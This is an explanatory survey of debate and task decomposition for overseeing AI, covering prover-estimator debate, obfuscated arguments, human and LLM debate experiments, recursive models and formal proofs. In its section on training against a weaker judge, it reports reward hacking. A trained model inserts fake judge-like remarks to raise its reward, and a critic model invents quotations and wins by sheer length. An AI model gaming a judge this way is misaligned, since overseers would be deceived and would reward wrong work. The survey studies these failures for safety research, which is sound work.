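The 2025 definition of stability was flawed because it didn't cover Bob's strategy of claiming that exactly one of ten parts is false. It limited the errors in Bob's conditional probabilities, meaning the probability he gives to each subclaim once the earlier ones are settled. If all ten parts are in fact true, he is only 10 percentage points off on each part taken alone. But once nine have turned out to be true, he has to say that the tenth is certainly false, which is an error of 100 percentage points. The corrected definition covers this strategy because it uses the probability of each subclaim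 taken alone.

### A narrower version of the hypothesis

Prover-estimator debate needs a claim tree whose leaves the judge can verify. The tree also has to stay stable at every level, and Alice has to know the answer to every subclaim in it. Fewer questions have such a tree, but the judge gets some protection against false answers whose flaws nobody can find, which the original hypothesis did not provide.

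Even if Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can keep her from gaining by dishonesty, but honest arguments that are unstable may also lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think debate should fail this way, because people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgments.

Sometimes Alice can replace an unstable argument with a stable one. A large program may work only if all of its functions do, so an argument that checks them one by one is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice instead provide many tests of the program's behaviour. Bob may doubt that any single test proves much, but together the tests can show that the program probably works.

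The engine with 200 weak clues also does well on this measure. Even if half of the clues turned out to be absent, the odds of failure based on the other half would still be about 130 to 1. The judge would still have trouble weighing the clues, but no single clue matters much. Mathematical proofs, by contrast, are easy to check step by step but unstable.

The 2025 version of the paper included a general way to make arguments stable, which was to find enough independent pieces of evidence for every human judgment and take a majority vote. The revised version no longer contains this result. The method also required knowing that the evidence was independent, which the judge can't establish by checking one piece at a time. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note from 2026, works through a case in which all the evidence depends on the same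 mistaken assumption. Each piece is rarely wrong, but when one is wrong they all are, so a vote among a thousand pieces is no more reliable than a single piece.

### Barnes's response

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the result from *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) online, Barnes commented that she was impressed by the technical work, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down recursively. She also called the paper's title, which the 2026 revision keeps, "a bit misleading".

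Irving replied that he agreed. According to the announcement itself, the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving hoped for more experiments with human participants and new datasets designed to expose obfuscated arguments, because he thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, asked Barnes to explain her view. He thought many people familiar with obfuscated arguments would see the paper as a significant advance. Barnes answered that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post, and that she had always regarded the problem as one of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same.

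In the same discussion, she pointed out that the definition of stability rules out any argument in which errors can add up, including a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition admits such arguments by allowing ρ to be greater than 1, but the reward for honesty shrinks so quickly that the theorem is of little practical use for long arguments.

Barnes saw two ways the problem might be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She thought her own debaters might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to detect when debaters understand a subject well enough to know which branch would contain an error. For example, they understand the proof behind a primality test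 in this way, but not a long list of possible factors.

Nobody in the discussion knew how often stable arguments exist. Pfau proposed finding out with questions such as whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters would see the textbook's proof but the judge would not. Because X may also have correct proofs that don't use Y, the debaters would have to argue about which approach is more natural, which depends on mathematical taste. Pfau admitted it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such debates.

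### An attempt to train the debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play the prover and the estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages. A stronger language model replaced the human judge. The estimator learned to match that model's verdicts on the subclaims, and the prover learned from its rewards after every five estimator updates.

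Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover barely changed from its initial model, and its average reward was usually negative. In a sample debate from a larger model, the prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50 percent.

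Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training, not merely to scale. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because models that fail to produce relevant subclaims aren't really playing the debate game yet. Training even the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days. Guan and Hou also kept the trees shallow and did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say that their results do not refute the protocol. The experiment does show that small models won't necessarily learn the protocol just because it rewards honesty in theory.

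## Later tests with debaters and language models

The prover in Guan and Hou's experiment had to split each claim into subclaims, but most experiments on debate have no claim tree. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a version in which the debaters argue in one continuous transcript and the judge reads all of it, without having to focus on a single crux. This should make debates less brittle, but some questions then take an enormous amount of work to resolve, and others may become impossible to resolve. Such experiments can show whether opposed debaters help a weak judge. Evidence on whether tasks break down into small steps comes mostly from separate work, in which language models split up a task and solve the pieces.

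### Debates about a hidden text

The early experiments used hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), had people who knew a passage write one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole passage then chose between the answers, and the arguments did not help them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, added a round of counter-arguments, but the judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

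Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result a year later in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for a single answer that is correct half the time. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, although the debates were 68 percent as long. With human debaters, who were more skilled than AI debaters, debate worked better and consultancy worse.

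Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found the same pattern with language models. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) attributes the drop to judges agreeing more often with stronger consultants. A gullible judge may explain part of the drop. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that an earlier AI judge believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time.

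Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained both the debaters and a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Stronger debaters still made the judge more accurate. The researchers also tried double consultancy, in which the judge hears a consultant argue for each answer but the consultants don't respond to each other.

| Protocol | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
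|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from judges hearing both sides. Judges were also about as accurate after one turn as after two, although a debate is supposed to use its turns to narrow a large argument down to something small.

In these experiments, the debaters could quote short extracts from a passage hidden from the judge, and the judge could see that the quotations were genuine, so there was little need to narrow the dispute. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak. If one debater quotes a sentence in which he looks at the water in the hold, the judge can settle the question without following a chain of reasoning. The question was hard only because the judge couldn't read the passage. Debate's advantage shrinks when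 the judge can read it, which suggests that some of that advantage came from finding evidence. Success with a hidden text therefore doesn't show that hard reasoning breaks down into easy steps.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others ran a more demanding test, in which weaker models judged stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and tasks with images. On many of these tasks, the judge had all the information and lacked only the skill to use it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's gains over consultancy were smaller here than in tests where passages were hidden from the judge. The paper then examines when debate helps a judge that lacks only skill.

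In their version, a proposer writes a solution and argues for it, and a critic says whether it agrees. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. They compare this with consultancy, which has no critic. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

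Elasky and colleagues scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also read samples of the verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the solution itself when it reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked the solution: consultancy / debate |
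|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges and made no significant difference to the other two. A simpler prompt for the judge halved the gain in the first row, to 7.3 points.

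In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often just summarised the criticism. Because these two differences occurred together, the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

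The main benefit was that judges approved fewer wrong solutions, with the share they wrongly approved falling by 7 to 10 percentage points. Wrong solutions to these tasks are unusually easy to refute. If a program should return the second-largest distinct number in a list, a critic can point out that it returns 5 for the list 5, 5, 3, and the judge can confirm the mistake in a few lines of working. A wrong rule for a puzzle likewise fails on a particular grid. The critic has to find the counterexample, but one always exists when the program is wrong, which isn't guaranteed for a bad research plan.

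Rebuttals again added little. In 94 to 99 percent of cases, judges who saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. Elasky and colleagues say their results motivate, but do not establish, the idea that debate can turn a vague judgment into smaller objections and claims that a judge can assess more reliably.

### People who start with the wrong idea

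Human judges bring their own beliefs to a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct these beliefs. They ran five experiments with 507 human judgments in total, as well as many more with language models as judges. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with ten specific questions about each.

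Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to start with the correct general belief about a topic and half with the wrong one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a specific question, in three turns each of no more than 100 words. For example, American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, but a person who thinks that no such aircraft ever existed will probably think the policy merely supported exploratory research.

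Human judges were correct 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent after it. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the judges chose between only two answers, so their final accuracy was less than eight points above guessing.

The debaters had no hidden passage to quote from, and the judges had not studied the subjects. A judge who hears two 300-word accounts of aviation policy can compare how coherent they are but can't check many of the claims. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can correct a mistaken belief than that it can lead a judge to a statement the judge can verify.

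Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the p-value was 1.0, so the experiment gives no statistical support for this claim.

Language models were less consistent judges. When no one tried to give the models a prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the fall may be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had much less to gain from a debate than the human judges.

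Combining several people's answers by a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best human result. This is encouraging for proposals to have several people judge each step to make the judgments more reliable. Letting judges discuss the question first is riskier. In panels of similar people, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer changed its mind, even when those who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer changed their minds more often.

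### Training against a weaker judge

A judge that does well with untrained debaters may still do badly once the debaters learn its weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model trains on an AI judge's verdicts. Reward hacking means exploiting the judge's mistakes for a higher reward instead of doing the task better.

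The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems like those in a well-known American school competition. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not learn during the experiment. In the baseline, one copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct. Her reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, a second copy, Bob, wrote a short critique before the vote, and his reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

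| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| AI judge, debate | 74.7% |
| Reward for the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. In the baseline, accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising, because Alice had learned to add remarks that appeared to come from the judge or Bob. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such remarks by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

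Bob's useful criticisms mostly pointed to a skipped step or an unjustified claim in Alice's solution. This is close to what debate is supposed to do, because it gives the judge one place to look. But Bob also learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge found convincing. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate leads players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. Their 150-word limit kept the game balanced but left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake. Ought's experts had the same problem with their short rebuttals.

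They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words. Bob then bluffed by inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal helped this judge a good deal, though it had made no difference to the stronger one. This is some evidence that extra turns matter more when the judge can't solve the problem alone, but Alice's rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

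Kenton and colleagues found that Bob learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when trained only to do that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A debater can thus recognize that an answer is wrong and still have trouble convincing this judge.

In a separate test without Bob, they told Alice to write her solutions in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and soon fell. They suspect that the formatting distracted the model from the mathematics. The judge still read each solution as a whole, so the test shows only that numbering the steps doesn't protect a judge, not whether judging each step separately would.

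The rules of the game also removed some of debate's theoretical advantage. In the formal protocols, one bad step is enough to decide the debate, but in this game the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. Because a wrong argument can end in a right answer, the judge might still have to solve the whole problem after finding a bad step.

### Arithmetic in steps

Experiments on decomposition test whether a language model does better when it solves a problem in pieces. Ought uses "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task. A good result means much more if the model came up with the recipe than if a researcher supplied it.

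In an early test, the research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, arithmetic problems with nested brackets, such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. The prompt contained ten examples, which showed every intermediate line in one version and only the problem and its answer in the other.

| Levels of nesting | Correct in steps | Correct directly | Answers in steps with a broken format |
|---|---|---|---|
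| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 46.3% |

Working in steps helped at every level. GPT-3 did no better when EleutherAI padded the direct version with blank spaces to match the length of the stepwise version, so the extra computing time of a longer answer doesn't explain the improvement.

Accuracy also fell faster than it would have with a constant error rate per level. A 66.4 percent chance of success at each level would have given 44 percent accuracy at level 2 and 29 percent at level 3. Longer expressions made the individual steps harder too, and GPT-3 often made mistakes with the brackets.

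In this test GPT-3 had access to the whole calculation as it worked. A second test was closer to factored cognition. EleutherAI defined a series of functions, each of which called the previous one twice, and used separate prompts to split a call into smaller ones and to combine the results. Accuracy was 22.0, 5.7 and 0.9 percent at the three depths, compared with 2.8, 0.6 and 0 percent for direct answers. The number of smaller calls doubles at each level, which creates many more chances for a mistake.

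Brackets in an arithmetic problem show which step to do first, but in a word problem the model has to work out what to calculate. If it can't, splitting up the arithmetic doesn't help. On MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each, GPT-3 scored between 20.8 and 22.5 percent, while guessing would give 20. EleutherAI suggests that the written solutions GPT-3 learned from were messy and left out the conceptual leap from the story to the calculation, such as realising that distance equals speed times time.

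### A million moves without a mistake

Current models make far fewer errors than GPT-3, but even a small error rate ruins a long enough task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) overcame this problem in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading models working alone could handle only five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

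Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a general strategy, and returned the next move and the new positions. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other.

If a single answer is correct with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, then requiring a lead of k votes gives the right answer with probability

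1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model is right 99 percent of the time. The chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is then:

| Required lead | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | Practically zero |
| 3 votes | 34% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% |
| 5 votes | 99.99% |

GPT-4.1 mini made fewer errors than this, so a lead of three was enough, and the system completed the puzzle perfectly.

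The calculation assumes that mistakes on a given move are independent, which was only roughly true. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. The model was also wrong about 10 percent of the time when its answer was longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments), compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter answers. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded answers that were too long or had the wrong format, which eliminated many of the repeated mistakes.

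Voting works only if the correct answer is the most likely one. If most calls get a position wrong in the same way, more votes make the system more likely to choose the wrong move.

The puzzle is also ideal for splitting up, because a new worker can continue from the position of the disks without knowing the earlier moves. The programmers in Ought's relay had no such summary, and some of them spent a whole turn reading notes. Meyerson and colleagues also divided the puzzle into single moves themselves and gave the model the strategy. Models often suggest this strategy when asked, but the researchers provided it to test execution separately from what they call insight.

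Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version for multiplying long numbers. Models proposed ways to split the problem, other models voted on the proposals, and the process repeated until the pieces were small. They describe the early results as promising. The models found the split themselves in this case, although multiplication also has a well-known one. They consider it an open question whether some important problems can't be decomposed, or have decompositions that are too hard to discover. They hope to find useful steps that are smaller than the whole problem but larger than the basic operations of a computer chip. For debate, a person would also have to be able to judge those steps.

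### Models that choose their own splits

More recent systems let the model decide how to split the task. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a very long input sits in a programming environment, and the model writes code to look at parts of it instead of reading it all at once. The model can send parts to further language model calls and adjust its approach based on the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a recursive version of GPT-5 mini outperformed ordinary GPT-5 on difficult tests with long inputs and cost less per query. It attributes the benefit to shorter calls, because models become less accurate as their input grows.

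This is better evidence about discovery than the Towers of Hanoi, because nobody gave the model a procedure for the particular input. But the model mainly splits the text. A large collection of documents often has natural pieces, such as files or chapters, and the answer to a question about it may depend on only a few of them.

The model can also miss evidence scattered across the pieces, like the eight mentions of a burning smell in the heater reports. It can quickly search every report for the word "burning", but only if something has already given it a reason to look for it.

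*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design in which a model can open a fresh context for a subproblem while it reasons. The new call solves the subproblem and returns only its answer, so its working does not fill up the context of the call above. This exchange is much like one in HCH. The system still keeps the working in its complete record, so a supervisor could inspect it later.

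*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any computable problem has a recursive decomposition. If each call can hold an amount of text S, the whole system can carry out computations exponentially long in S. A model that keeps everything in one context would need exponentially more room for the same computations. The result resembles the 2018 theorem on debate, which showed that a judge with little time could settle questions about enormous computations.

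Because the theorem covers any computable problem, it removes one possible objection to factored cognition, that small contexts are too small for large problems. But the steps it guarantees are steps of a computation. A person may be able to check every one of them without learning whether to trust the answer, as with the arithmetic inside a neural network. The theorem also doesn't show that a trained model will find a good way to split a problem.

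### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal mathematics comes closest to meeting every condition of the hypothesis. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or AI system must break a proof down until every step follows from the axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. A small program checks every step, so nobody has to judge how plausible a step looks, and the rules of logic guarantee that correct steps lead to a correct conclusion. If the checker works properly and the axioms are consistent, no proof of a false statement will pass.

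Formal proofs, where available, also solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Lean checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow, so the honest side no longer needs to know where the flaw is. The proof doesn't need to be debated either, because the computer can check the whole tree.

Finding the proof is still hard, and so is stating what it should prove. A formal statement can be correct but mean something different from what its reader thinks it means. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. One can therefore prove that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, although the answer in ordinary arithmetic is −1. The checker correctly accepts the proof, but a reader who doesn't know the convention will misunderstand what was proved.

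In longer formal statements, any of the definitions can differ from the ordinary meaning of its term. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' Lean proof for doubly-efficient debate covers a variant of their theorem with different constants, so anyone relying on it has to compare the two versions. A person must still read the formal statement and its definitions, although these are usually much shorter than the proof. Two debaters could help, since one could point out the mismatched definition.

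Outside mathematics, most of the work is translating a claim into a formal statement. A company might prove that a program never sends a customer's file to an outside address, but the proof wouldn't rule out the program copying the same information into a public log unless the definition of a leak included logs. Nobody has a formal statement of the claim that a research direction is promising.
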